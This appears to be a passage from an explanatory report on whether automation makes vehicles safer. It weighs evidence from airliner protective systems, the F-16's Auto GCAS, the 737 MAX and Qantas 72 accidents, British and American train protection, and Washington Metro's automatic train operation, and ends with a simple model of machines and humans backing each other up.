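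Comparing generations at the same age would remove the effect of wear and some of the effect of resale. But ten-year-old generation 3 and generation 4 jets mostly flew in different decades, so everything in the list above would still differ. The best comparison would be between two generations flown by the same airline in the same years, on similar routes, with the same training, maintenance and management. If one generation still had a better safety record, that would be good evidence that the aircraft made the difference.

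Nobody appears to have published such a study of airliners, and accidents are too rare for one airline's data to answer the question. At Airbus's rates, an airline that made a million flights a year with each generation would expect about 1.4 fatal accidents in ten years with generation 3 and 0.4 with generation 4. Researchers would have to pool data from many airlines or count less serious events, such as unstable approaches.

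The nearest equivalent is a study of American light aircraft, described by the Flight Safety Foundation, that compared glass cockpits with conventional dials in aircraft with similar airframes and engines. Over two years, the total accident rates were about the same, but the fatal accident rate was higher with glass cockpits. The pilots' association AOPA later reported that glass cockpits had a "negligible" effect among similar aircraft, and noted that newer, more powerful models probably fly more at night and in cloud. Neither result transfers directly to airliners, because private pilots often fly alone and a glass cockpit is mainly a different display. But they show that an apparent effect of new technology can shrink or reverse when the aircraft compared are similar.

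### The FAA working group

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) produced the most thorough review of how airline pilots use automation, and reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its members came from regulators, manufacturers, airlines, a pilots' union and universities. They studied 26 accidents, 734 incident reports, and observations of normal flights, and they interviewed manufacturers and airlines.

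The group judged that automated systems had "contributed significantly" to safety, but did not estimate how many accidents they had prevented. It also found that the aviation system relies on pilots to deal with problems. Only one flight in ten went exactly as the crew had first programmed it, and observers recorded an equipment malfunction on 20 percent of normal flights. Most malfunctions were not dangerous, and many had nothing to do with automation, so the 20 percent figure does not measure how often pilots prevented accidents.

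Some of the faults were in the automation, though. In 2005, a software error on a Boeing 777 near Perth allowed data from a sensor with a known fault to reach the autopilot and the main flight computer. The crew had no checklist for the resulting upset and relied on their own skill to recover the aircraft. Accident statistics don't count the accidents that pilots prevent on flights like this one, or those that autopilots prevent.

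The accidents showed the opposite problem. Pilots were overconfident in the automation in about a quarter of them and out of the control loop in more than half. More than 60 percent involved an error in flying by hand. The group chose these 26 accidents for their relevance to managing the flight path, so the percentages don't describe airline accidents in general, and each accident accounts for about four percentage points. The figures confirm that the failures Bainbridge predicted happen to professionals, but they don't measure how often.

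Ikomi (2002), in *A comparison of automation and mechanical related accidents in air carrier operations*, examined 16 years of American records and found that mechanical problems made a statistically significant contribution to the number of accidents, but automation problems did not. The analysis used only 16 yearly totals, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

Many airlines told the working group that pilots' manual skills were declining, but few had direct evidence, because airlines seldom measure those skills. The group recommended giving pilots more chances to practise flying by hand. It did not recommend less automation overall, and it attributed some of the problems to overly complex systems rather than automation itself. *Some Lessons Learned About Flight Deck Automated Systems* (2015), by Kathy Abbott of the FAA, a co-chair of the group, also advises against treating aircraft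 automation as a single system.

### Why pilots are not like drivers

Airline pilots have supervised partial automation for decades with very few fatal accidents. This is strong evidence that some people can do it safely, but pilots work under conditions that drivers do not share.

An airliner has two trained pilots. One flies or manages the autopilot while the other monitors, and standard procedures require them to check each other's entries and announce important changes. Most drivers have nobody to notice when they stop watching. But the working group found that pilots often cross-checked each other too little.

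Pilots also train on the specific aircraft they fly and must pass regular tests, usually in a simulator where instructors can make systems fail. A driver can buy a car with ACC and lane centering and use both the same day. But pilots' formal training still leaves gaps. In a Boeing survey that the working group cites, 61 percent of pilots repeatedly had trouble with the flight management computer during their first six months on a new type, and only 25 percent said their training had prepared them adequately.

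Pilots usually have more time, too. Cruising takes up 57 percent of a typical 90-minute flight but accounts for only 10 percent of fatal accidents, according to Boeing, while landing takes up 1 percent and accounts for 35 percent. Per minute, landing is about 200 times as likely as cruising to end in a fatal accident. Much of the difference is due to the ground being close, but a crew at cruising altitude also has the extra minutes that Norman described. ICAO warns, however, that a loss of control in flight often develops quickly and leaves little chance to recover.

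Some differences favour drivers. A car can often stop at the roadside, and lane centering is easier to check than an autopilot, because a pilot may have to work out which of several modes is active. Mode selection errors figured in 27 percent of the accidents that the working group reviewed. Nobody seems to have measured how much these differences matter, so we cannot tell from aviation's record how safe partial automation would be with a single, untrained supervisor who has only seconds to act.

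## Aircraft systems that step in when pilots err

The effect of protective automation is easier to isolate than that of an autopilot, because each protective system targets a particular type of accident. If the system works, that type should decline more than others.

| System | What it senses | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain warning | Height above the ground and, in newer versions, position on a stored map | Up to about a minute before impact | Warns the crew |
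| Airborne collision avoidance | Distance and altitude of nearby aircraft | Usually 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach | Instructs the crew to climb or descend |
| Flight envelope protection | Speed, bank and the angle of the wing to the air | As the aircraft nears a limit | Blocks or resists the pilot's command |
| Automatic ground collision avoidance | Position, flight path and a stored map | Less than a second before recovery becomes impossible | Takes control, then hands it back |

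### Terrain warning

In a controlled flight into terrain (CFIT), the crew fly a working aircraft into the ground without realising how close it is. American regulators required a ground proximity warning system on airliners from the mid-1970s. The system measured height by bouncing radio waves off the ground directly below. If the height fell too fast, an alarm sounded and a recorded voice said "pull up".

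The instrument pointed straight down, so it could not detect a cliff ahead until the ground below began to rise. Designers also had to suppress most warnings once the wheels and flaps were down, or the alarm would have sounded at every landing. A crew descending steadily towards the ground short of the runway might get no warning. In December 1995, the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, got about 12 seconds' warning of a mountain. They tried to climb but left the speed brakes extended, and 159 people died.

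The terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS), which reached airliners in the late 1990s, adds a terrain database. It locates the aircraft on the stored map and projects its flight path, so it can typically give a first warning about a minute before impact and an urgent one about half a minute before.

Airbus reports that the rate of fatal CFIT accidents fell by 94 percent over the last 20 years. Over the same period, the share of flights by jets with both TAWS and a flight management system, the computer that manages the route, rose from 68 to 99 percent. The share by jets lacking at least one of these systems fell by 97 percent, from 32 to 1 percent. We would expect the two declines to be this close if almost all of these crashes happened to jets without the equipment. But the last airlines to install it were probably weaker in other ways too, and the pilots of equipped jets also had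 better navigation displays.

General improvements in training and regulation should have reduced other accidents as well. Over the same 20 years, the rate of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight fell by 72 percent, to 28 percent of its original level, while the rate of CFIT accidents fell to 6 percent of its original level. If general improvements alone would have cut CFIT accidents by 72 percent, something specific to terrain must have cut the remainder by nearly four fifths. This comparison is much better evidence than the overall decline in accidents, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the warnings and how much from the displays.

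A warning helps only if the crew believe it. In 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia flew into Mount Salak, 38 seconds after its terrain warning system (TAWS) first sounded. The captain had assumed that the terrain database was wrong and switched the warning off. All 45 people aboard died. The investigators' simulations showed that the crew could have waited more than 20 seconds after the first warning and still avoided the crash.

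### Collisions between aircraft

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. TCAS uses the delay in each reply to calculate the other aircraft's distance, and uses successive replies to estimate the time to the closest approach. It first alerts the crew to the traffic and then, if the danger grows, issues an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. Pilots usually fly the manoeuvre themselves, though on some newer Airbus jets the autopilot can do it.

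TCAS reduces the risk of collision by an estimated 67 to 80 percent, according to safety studies. These estimates rely mainly on simulated encounters, because real collisions are too rare to compare rates with and without the system. They therefore depend on assumptions about how often and how quickly pilots follow the system's instructions.

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The only controller on duty was covering two workstations, and maintenance had disabled part of the system that should have warned of the conflict. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the freighter's crew to descend. The freighter descended. The Tupolev's crew discussed the contradiction but followed the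 controller, who did not know about the TCAS instructions and repeated the order to descend. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, and all 71 people aboard died.

TCAS had given both crews correct instructions. The rules were at fault, because the guidance available to the Tupolev's crew did not make clear whether TCAS or the controller took priority. In 2001, two Japan Airlines jets had come within about a hundred metres of each other after one crew followed a controller instead of TCAS. After Überlingen, international rules explicitly required pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller contradicted it. Engineers also improved the logic TCAS uses to reverse an instruction when the other aircraft does not comply.

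TCAS also depends on the other aircraft's equipment. In 2006, a business jet whose transponder was not transmitting collided with a Boeing 737 over Brazil, and all 154 people on the 737 died. Neither crew got a warning. Near the ground, TCAS stops giving instructions to climb or descend, partly because a descent could be dangerous there. In January 2025, a regional jet about to land in Washington collided with a military helicopter. For this reason, the jet's crew had received a traffic alert about 20 seconds earlier but no instruction on how to avoid the helicopter.

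### Flight envelope protection

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle of attack (the angle at which it meets the air) is too steep. On fly-by-wire jets, the computers can block a command that would stall the aircraft or roll it too far. On most Airbus models, pulling the stick all the way back raises the angle of attack only to the steepest safe value, and the bank cannot exceed 67 degrees. Boeing's 777 and 787 instead make the controls harder to move near a limit, so a pilot can exceed it by using enough force.

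Airbus reports that fatal loss-of-control accidents are 91 percent less frequent in generation 4 jets, which have these protections, than in generation 3. Over the last decade, generation 3 had about 0.06 of these accidents per million flights and generation 4 had none. Generation 4 made well over 100 million flights in that time, so at generation 3's rate it would be expected to have had at least six. At that rate, the chance of having none would be less than one in 400.

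So the difference is probably real, but the protections may not account for all of it. The two generations also differ in age and in who flies them. Generation 3's rate of 0.06 corresponds to only about eight accidents. The two 737 MAX crashes, to which automation contributed, make up roughly a quarter of that rate if Airbus classed them as loss of control.

Envelope protection can also shut off when a crew most needs it. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. Without reliable speeds, the computers disconnected the autopilot and removed the protection against stalling. The crew then stalled the aircraft and did not recover, and 228 people died.

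### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

Controlled flight into terrain accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, Lockheed Martin's page about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System it developed with the US Air Force and NASA. Pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns, become disoriented or focus too much on a target.

The Air Force first tried warnings. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six warning systems without any change in its accident rate per flight hour. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and the systems often sounded so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off. Lane departure warning on its own likewise had no measurable effect in cars in the PARTS data.

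Auto GCAS, which entered service in 2014, can act without the pilot:

1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain.
2. In flight, the system uses satellite and inertial navigation to locate the aircraft and find the highest ground ahead.
3. It continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began at that moment.
4. When that path is about to touch the terrain, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.
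5. Once the aircraft is clear, it returns control to the pilot.

This works better than a fixed minimum altitude because a fast, steep dive needs much more height for recovery than a shallow one.

Burns's team had pilots dive towards the ground at many angles to find out how late the system should act. The pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The team therefore set the recovery to begin when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained, later than a pilot in control would normally wait. If the aircraft gets that close, the pilot has almost certainly made a mistake or lost consciousness.

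If one low dive in 100,000 would end in a crash and an early warning sounded in 1 percent of the safe ones, pilots would hear about 1,000 false warnings for every true one and would have good reason to ignore them. A system can avoid most false activations by waiting until a person has no time to respond, but then it has to take control itself.

The designers ranked preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*. Pilots may switch off a system that gives too many nuisance warnings, and it then cannot protect them. After more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in a 2010 test project, engineers continued to adjust the altitude buffers and predicted flight paths to reduce unwanted activations, as Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports. Pilots had resisted the idea at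 first, but in Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, Mark Skoog of NASA described "a complete reversal in pilot opinion" within weeks of the system's introduction.

In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch said that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a report on Israel's plan to install it. Lockheed Martin's page gives the same total but describes an installation planned for 2020 as still to come, so the count may be years out of date. The lower count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft in Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* is probably even older. The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025) adds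 three saved F-22s, which use a simpler version that acts at a preset altitude.

Auto GCAS "saves" are more credible than most such counts, because the system acts so late that the pilot is less likely to have recovered without help. In one case, a student pilot had lost consciousness and was heading for the ground when the system pulled the aircraft up. Other cases are less clear. The first pilot whom the system saved also pulled back on the stick, at seven times the force of gravity, and recovered about 1,300 feet higher than the system would have alone. The best evidence would be a lower rate of CFIT crashes per flight hour after 2014 in F-16s with the system than in those that did not yet have it. The laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of fatal CFIT accidents, but that figure describes the system's expected performance, not a measured reduction.

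The US Marine Corps's older F/A-18 Hornets have a related system that warns the crew first and recovers the aircraft only if they do not respond. Briggs (2026), in *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*, reports that testers used 16 of the system's 64 test flights to check for false warnings and recoveries. The system cannot move the Hornet's manual throttles, so it has to recover the aircraft with whatever thrust the pilot has set.

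### An automatic landing in Colorado

Garmin's Autoland can take over the rest of a flight in some light aircraft. It chooses an airport, flies there, announces the emergency by radio, lands and stops the engines. A passenger can start it with a button, and it starts by itself if the pilot stops touching the controls for long enough or the cabin loses pressure. More than 2,500 aircraft have it, and its only recorded emergency use went well, according to Daleo (2026), *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*.

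On 20 December 2025, a King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. Garmin's Emergency Autoland took over and landed the aircraft at an airport near Denver. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks. They faced cloud, ice and mountains, did not know why the pressure had failed, and chose to leave the system on while they monitored it.

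One successful landing is weak evidence of reliability, since a system that failed half the time would have an even chance of passing its first test. These pilots could also have taken over if Autoland had malfunctioned, unlike a passenger next to an unconscious pilot. The flight did expose a weakness in the system, which the operator described as all-or-nothing. The pilots could not keep the parts that helped and do the rest themselves, and Autoland wrongly broadcast that the pilot was incapacitated.

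### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending brief, false spikes in angle-of-attack data. The flight computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall and pushed the nose down. The captain pulled back on the stick immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It dropped more than 600 feet, and less than three minutes later it pitched down again. At least 119 of the 315 people aboard were injured, 12 of them seriously. Many had not been wearing seat belts and hit the ceiling.

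The A330 had three sources of data to protect against this kind of fault. When one value suddenly jumped, the computers ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But because of a flaw in the software that combined the sensors' readings, the computers could accept a second spike as real if it was present just as that period ended.

Australian investigators found that this type of unit had produced such spikes on only three known occasions in more than 128 million hours of operation, and the spikes made an aircraft dive only on this flight. Stall protection has probably prevented far more harm than it caused here, although nobody can count the stalls it prevented.

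### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors. When the measured angle of attack was too high during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It intervened as stall protection would, without a request from the pilot, although Boeing did not describe it as stall protection.

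On each flight, MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. One activation could move the tail by 2.5 degrees, although an early safety analysis had assumed 0.6. If the pilot corrected the movement and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS activated again five seconds later. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX was reading about 21 degrees too high, and the plane's automated MCAS system repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control, and 189 people died. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX killed 157.

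Pilots could disable MCAS with two switches that cut electrical power to the tail adjustment, as Boeing's procedure for an uncontrolled tail movement required. The evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, used the switches with help from a third pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. The crew that crashed the next day never used them. The Ethiopian crew did, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to adjust the tail by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed.

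On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the electric motor from moving the tail to push the nose down. MCAS bypassed this cutoff, so pulling back, the most natural reaction, no longer stopped the motor. Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare the readings from both sensors and shut down if they differed too much. It can now activate only once for each high reading, and the pilot can always overcome it by pulling on the column.

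### When protective automation is safe

**Independent sensing** matters most when a false reading can trigger a dangerous manoeuvre. Suppose each sensor gives a false high reading once in 100,000 flights. Over the 35 million flights that larger jets make in a year, a system that relied on one sensor would activate wrongly about 350 times. If it needed two sensors to agree and their faults were unrelated, it would activate wrongly about once in 300 years. But faults are often related, as when ice affected the Air France jet's speed sensors together. A system with only two sensors also has no way to identify the faulty one when they disagree, so it may have to switch off. Designers then have to decide whether losing the protection is safer than acting on bad data.

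Limited authority can mean small movements or a short intervention. Auto GCAS makes a violent manoeuvre but returns control to the pilot within seconds. Each MCAS movement was much gentler, but the system could repeat it without limit, and the movements added up to more than the crews could overcome. A designer who tests only a single activation would miss this danger.

A system can avoid false activations more easily when it can wait longer before acting. An F-16's system can wait until the last second because the jet can roll and pull up violently. An airliner full of passengers can't do that, so its terrain system has to act earlier, when more of the activations will be mistaken. This is a good reason for airliner terrain systems to warn the crew instead of taking control, since a false warning leads to an unnecessary climb, while a false activation of the A330's stall protection put people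 in hospital.

An easy override lets pilots stop a system that is wrong, but they can also use it when the system is right. The captain near Mount Salak overrode a correct warning, and the Tupolev's crew disregarded a correct instruction. The MAX crews faced a false activation and had to find out what was moving the tail before they could stop it. An override improves safety only if pilots are more likely to use it when the system is wrong than when it is right. For that, they need to know that the system has acted and why, and they need a rule for which source to trust when they have no time to work it out. On an F-16, an unconscious pilot can't override a correct recovery, and a conscious one can pull harder than the system does or switch it off.

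## Train protection systems that step in when drivers err

A train driver cannot steer, so most dangerous driving errors are errors of speed. The driver may run past a red signal, known as passing a signal at danger, onto track that another train may be using, or may take a curve or a restricted section too fast. These errors are simpler to detect than most pilot errors because a system needs only the train's speed and the places where it must slow down or stop. But a train can take more than a kilometre to stop, so the system must step in earlier than the F-16's, which waits until the last second.

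### From a horn to a braking curve

| System | What it checks | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic Warning System (AWS), Britain | Whether the next signal is at caution or danger | Sounds a horn, and brakes only if the driver does not acknowledge it |
| Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), Britain | Speed at fixed points before certain signals, and whether the train passes one at red | Brakes |
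| Automatic train protection (ATP), including the European Train Control System (ETCS) | Speed against a calculated limit all the way to the stopping point | Warns, then brakes |
| Positive train control (PTC), United States | Speed and position against signals, speed limits, work zones and switches | Warns, then brakes |

AWS gives a warning that the driver must acknowledge to cancel (Smith 2001, *Transportation Disasters*). TPWS acts without the driver's agreement but checks the train only at certain points, while ATP supervises the whole approach. For this reason, Britain's rail regulator, ORR, rates ETCS as a higher level of risk control than TPWS (*Mainline operators*).

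ATP enforces a limit called a braking curve. A train that slows at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, so the highest speed from which it can stop within a distance *d* is √(2*ad*).

A train travelling at 160 km/h, or 44.4 metres per second, whose brakes slow it by 0.7 metres per second every second, needs 44.4² ÷ 1.4, or about 1,410 metres, to stop. If the brakes take three seconds to act, the train covers another 133 metres first, so the system must intervene about 1,540 metres before the stopping point. The permitted speed falls along the braking curve, to 95 km/h at 500 metres and 43 km/h at 100 metres. A driver who brakes early enough stays below the curve and never notices the system.

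The same formula explains why TPWS has speed checks as well as a stop at the signal. If there are 180 metres of clear track beyond a red signal, a train that starts braking only at the signal can stop within that distance if it is travelling at 57 km/h or less, but a faster train has to start braking earlier.

The curve works only if the train can brake at the rate it assumes. If wet leaves halved the grip in this example, a train that began braking at 1,410 metres would still be doing 113 km/h at the stopping point. Poor grip may have contributed to a collision at Talerddig in Wales in October 2024. The accident investigators RAIB (2026) report that a train failed to stop in a passing loop and hit another head-on at about 30 mph, killing one passenger. RSSB's *Annual Health and Safety Report 2024/25* notes that the line had ETCS and that the rails were slippery.

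### The warning at Ladbroke Grove

On 5 October 1999, a commuter train leaving London's Paddington station passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and collided with an express. *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) records a combined speed of 209 km/h and 31 deaths, and classes the accident as one that automatic train protection (ATP) would have prevented.

The commuter train had AWS, but the driver acknowledged the horn and did not stop. AWS makes the same sound for a yellow signal, which may only require the driver to slow down, as for a red one, which requires a stop. Drivers on a busy line hear it constantly and can come to press the button out of habit, whether or not they have read the signal. AWS does nothing more once the button is pressed, so it can protect against a driver being unconscious but not against one who is awake and mistaken about the signal.

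### Fatal accidents in Britain

Evans lists the 81 fatal collisions, derailments and overruns on Britain's main lines from 1967 to 2019, and marks 32 that automatic train protection (ATP) would have prevented. Those 32 accidents caused 124 of the 321 deaths. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) became widespread around 2003.

| Years | Train-kilometres (billions) | Fatal accidents ATP would have prevented | Other fatal accidents |
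|---|---|---|---|
| 1967–1986 | 8.55 | 24 | 36 |
| 1987–2001 | 6.75 | 8 | 11 |
| 2002–2019 | 10.01 | 0 | 2 |

These records show no fatal accidents since Ladbroke Grove that a train protection system could have prevented. At the 1987 to 2001 rate, there would have been about 12 from 2002 to 2019. However, accidents that no such system could have stopped also became much rarer. If the preventable accidents had declined only in the same proportion, about 1.5 would have been expected, with nearly a one in four chance of seeing none. Better track, trains and training, rather than TPWS, could therefore explain most of the fall in both kinds of accident.

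Evans also estimated the average number of deaths a year for 2003 at 4.1 without TPWS and 2.5 with it. This reduction of about 40 percent was calculated, not observed. Evans calls TPWS a major contributor to the longer decline, "though far from the only" one.

Britain had 306 signals passed at danger in 2024/25, up 6 percent on the year before and continuing a four-year rise, according to RSSB, the rail industry's safety body. But RSSB's measure of the risk from these incidents was 52 percent of its 2006 level. TPWS was already in place in 2006, so this comparison excludes any reduction in risk from its introduction. The number of incidents can rise while the risk falls because most trains that pass a red signal stop before the point where they could hit something. RSSB's *Train operations* attributes a jump in the risk measure in 2023/24 to the few that did reach that point.

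British drivers still pass red signals regularly, but the railway has become much better at preventing the consequences. The timing of the recent rise doesn't fit well with the idea that drivers have grown careless because they expect the system to stop them, since TPWS had been in use for well over a decade before the rise began. ORR's figures also show that errors fell during the pandemic, when fewer trains ran, and by April 2024 had not returned to their April 2020 level.

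### Europe and the United States

Evans found a similar long decline across Europe, according to ETSC's *European rail accident rate declined by 80% since 1990* (2021). Collisions, derailments and deaths fell by about 6 percent a year from 1990 to 2019, and the share of accidents caused by signals passed at danger dropped from 40 percent in the 1990s to 21 percent in the 2010s. Evans credits the spread of train protection. These figures imply that accidents from passed signals fell by roughly 85 percent between the two decades, and all others by about 62 percent. The gap between those two declines is a fairer measure of what train protection added than the full 85 percent.

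However, PACTS, a British transport safety council, summarises Evans's research as finding that the mix of broad causes did not change and that improvements were "across the board". The two summaries may use different periods or categories, but they point to different conclusions about train protection. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Safety Overview 2023* (2023) reports no recent decrease in signals passed at danger in Europe, and an increase in the minority of cases where the train went beyond the danger point, though countries record these incidents differently.

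American investigators have counted the accidents that positive train control (PTC) would have stopped. *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, from the federal rail regulator, FRA, lists four kinds: collisions between trains, derailments from excess speed, trains entering work zones, and trains running through switches left in the wrong position. Homendy (2019), then a member of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), told Congress that the first case was a 1969 collision of two commuter trains in Darien, Connecticut, which killed four people. The total had reached 154 by December 2020, when the railways finished installing PTC on 57,536 miles of route, according to NTSB (2021). One was the 2003 derailment of a Chicago commuter train travelling at 68 mph in a 10 mph zone. The first 150 accidents killed 303 people and injured about 6,800, FreightWaves reports.

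That total estimates how many accidents PTC could have prevented. It assumes that PTC would have worked each time, and it leaves out accidents that the NTSB did not investigate. It also stops just when PTC's actual effect could be tested. The NTSB had found about three such accidents a year for half a century, so without PTC around 18 more would be expected by the end of 2026. Counting how many have happened on equipped lines, per mile that trains ran, would show how much of the expected benefit PTC delivered. The comparison should start well before 2020, because railways switched PTC on line by line and some of the benefit would have come early.

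Even a perfect train protection system would prevent only a small share of railway deaths. According to Evans (2022) in *Rail Safety*, train accidents account for about 3 percent of railway deaths excluding suicides, and level crossings account for far more.

### When the driver watches the train

With the systems above, a person drives the train. Automatic train operation (ATO) accelerates the train, holds its speed and stops it at platforms, while a driver on board watches and can brake. A separate protection system keeps trains apart in either mode. The Washington Metro has switched between manual driving and ATO, so it is one of the few places where the two can be compared on the same tracks.

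Metro opened in 1976 with automatic train operation. In June 2009, a Red Line train under automatic control hit a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people and injuring 80 (The GW Hatchet, *Metro expands weekend hours automatic train operation*, 2025). Metro then had its drivers operate trains manually for the next 15 years.

Trains' *Only minor issues reported as DC Metrorail automation returns* (2024) reports that automatic train operation (ATO) did not cause the Fort Totten crash. Karmactive's *DC Metro Completes Automatic Train Operation on All Lines* attributes it to a faulty track circuit. These circuits detect a train by the electrical connection its wheels make between the rails. If a circuit fails to detect a stopped train, the protection system treats the track as clear and lets the next train approach at speed. A driver operating the train manually would have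 received the same false speed commands, so manual driving did not remove the fault. It could have helped only if it made drivers quicker to notice a train ahead, and at Fort Totten there was little time to do so.

While driving manually, Washington Metro's drivers ran 88 red signals between 2011 and 2016, or about 15 a year, according to METRO Magazine's *WMATA report on running red lights calls for capping speeds, brighter bulbs* (2016). Reducing these errors was one of Metro's main safety arguments for bringing back automatic train operation, which returned to the Red Line in December 2024 and to every line by June 2025.

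*Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025), from WMATA, the agency that runs Metro, reports no red-signal overruns in nearly four months on the automatic Red Line and three on the lines where people drove. The Red Line is just over a quarter of the system, according to FOX 5's *Washington Metrorail Safety Commission raises concerns about automated trains, overruns*. If automatic operation made no difference, there would still be about a 40% chance of all three overruns happening on the other lines.

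The later record is mixed. The city's rail safety regulator, WMSC (2026), counted 9 red-signal overruns in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. WMSC's *Rail Vehicle Operators Entering Stop and Proceed Mode Inspection* (2026) reports another 11 in the first half of 2026. A jump that large would happen by chance about one time in thirteen. Switching ATO on everywhere did not end the overruns, but these totals don't separate automatic from manual driving, so they don't show that trains under ATO ran any red signals.

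A likely reason is that drivers still take over in difficult situations. WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation Violations* (2024) describes Metro's draft plan for ATO, which kept manual driving for rail yards, bad weather, workers on the track, and stretches where trains in both directions share one track. Some of the overruns during the years of manual driving happened in such places. In one, a driver in a yard was moving a train from an unfamiliar position and did not know where the signal was. Drivers who spend most of the day under ATO now get less practice for these situations, as Bainbridge would have predicted, though nobody has shown that this caused the increase in 2026.

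### Trains that miss the platform

Station overruns, in which a train stops beyond the end of the platform, became a problem with ATO. Drivers had mostly avoided them. The table below gives WMATA's overrun counts for the first months. The last column adjusts for the Red Line's size, assuming that it runs a quarter of the service.

| Period | By hand | Automatic, Red Line | Automatic rate ÷ manual rate |
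|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Dec–15 Jan | 24 | 84 | 10.5 |
| 16 Jan–15 Feb | 24 | 69 | 8.6 |
| 16 Feb–15 Mar | 25 | 46 | 5.5 |
| 16 Mar–5 Apr | 17 | 13 | 2.3 |

The automatic trains overran about once in 3,200 stops. WMATA considers overruns a reliability issue and says comparable railways do not record them as safety events. WMSC disagrees, because a train that passes the platform could hit track workers and would be hard for passengers to leave in an emergency. In April 2025, WMSC at first refused to let WMATA extend ATO beyond the Red Line, citing 217 overruns since December, as Trains' *DC Metrorail blocked from expanded use of ATO system* reports.

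Overruns rose again when ATO reached the Blue, Orange and Silver lines, and WMSC recorded 1,904 in 2025, counting both modes. Software on one series of cars was part of the cause, and WMSC's *7K Railcar Software 6.2 Observation Run Inspection* (2025) describes a test of a fix. WMATA says that one fault it found, in how these cars detect the markers that show where to stop, is unrelated to the system that keeps trains apart.

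Every automatic overrun happened with a driver on board who could have braked. The counts exclude overruns that drivers prevented, so they don't measure how well drivers work as a backup. But a train approaching a platform slightly too fast looks normal until the last few seconds, and the driver has already seen thousands of good stops. RAIB's *Annual Report for 2024* describes a related difficulty in British station accidents, in which staff struggled to switch quickly from low mental load to demanding safety work.

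Washington officials have advanced a plan to let computers fully control the Red Line, McMurray (2026) reports for the Associated Press. Without drivers, Metro would have to automate the work they still do in yards, on shared tracks and on slippery rails, or find another way to handle it.

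## Automation as the backup and the human as the backup

Automatic train protection, AEB and Auto GCAS catch the human operator's errors, whereas automatic train operation and ACC with lane centering require the operator to catch the machine's errors. The clearest safety gains in cars, aircraft and trains have come from machines that back up people. This suggests the hypothesis that whether automation makes a task safer depends on whether the machine backs up the human or the human backs up the machine, rather than on how much of the task is automated.

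### A model with three numbers

Suppose that every road hazard leads to a crash unless the person or the automation responds. An alert driver misses a share *h* of hazards, and the automation misses a share *a*. A person supervising the automation misses a share *s* of the hazards the automation misses.

The risk in manual driving is then *h*. If the person drives and the automation is the backup, a crash requires both to miss the hazard, so the risk is *h* × *a*. If the automation drives and the person is the backup, the risk is *a* × *s*. The numbers in the table are invented.

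| Who drives | Who backs up | Calculation | Hazards that end in a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Nobody | 1% | 1% |
| Person | Emergency braking that misses half | 1% × 50% | 0.5% |
| Automation that misses 2% | Person who misses 30% | 2% × 30% | 0.6% |
| Automation that misses 2% | Person who misses 60% | 2% × 60% | 1.2% |

Emergency braking that misses half of all hazards does slightly better here than a continuous system that misses one in fifty, even when the continuous system has a fairly attentive supervisor. With a less attentive supervisor, the continuous system does worse than manual driving. The two break even at *s* = *h*/*a*, or 50 percent with these numbers.

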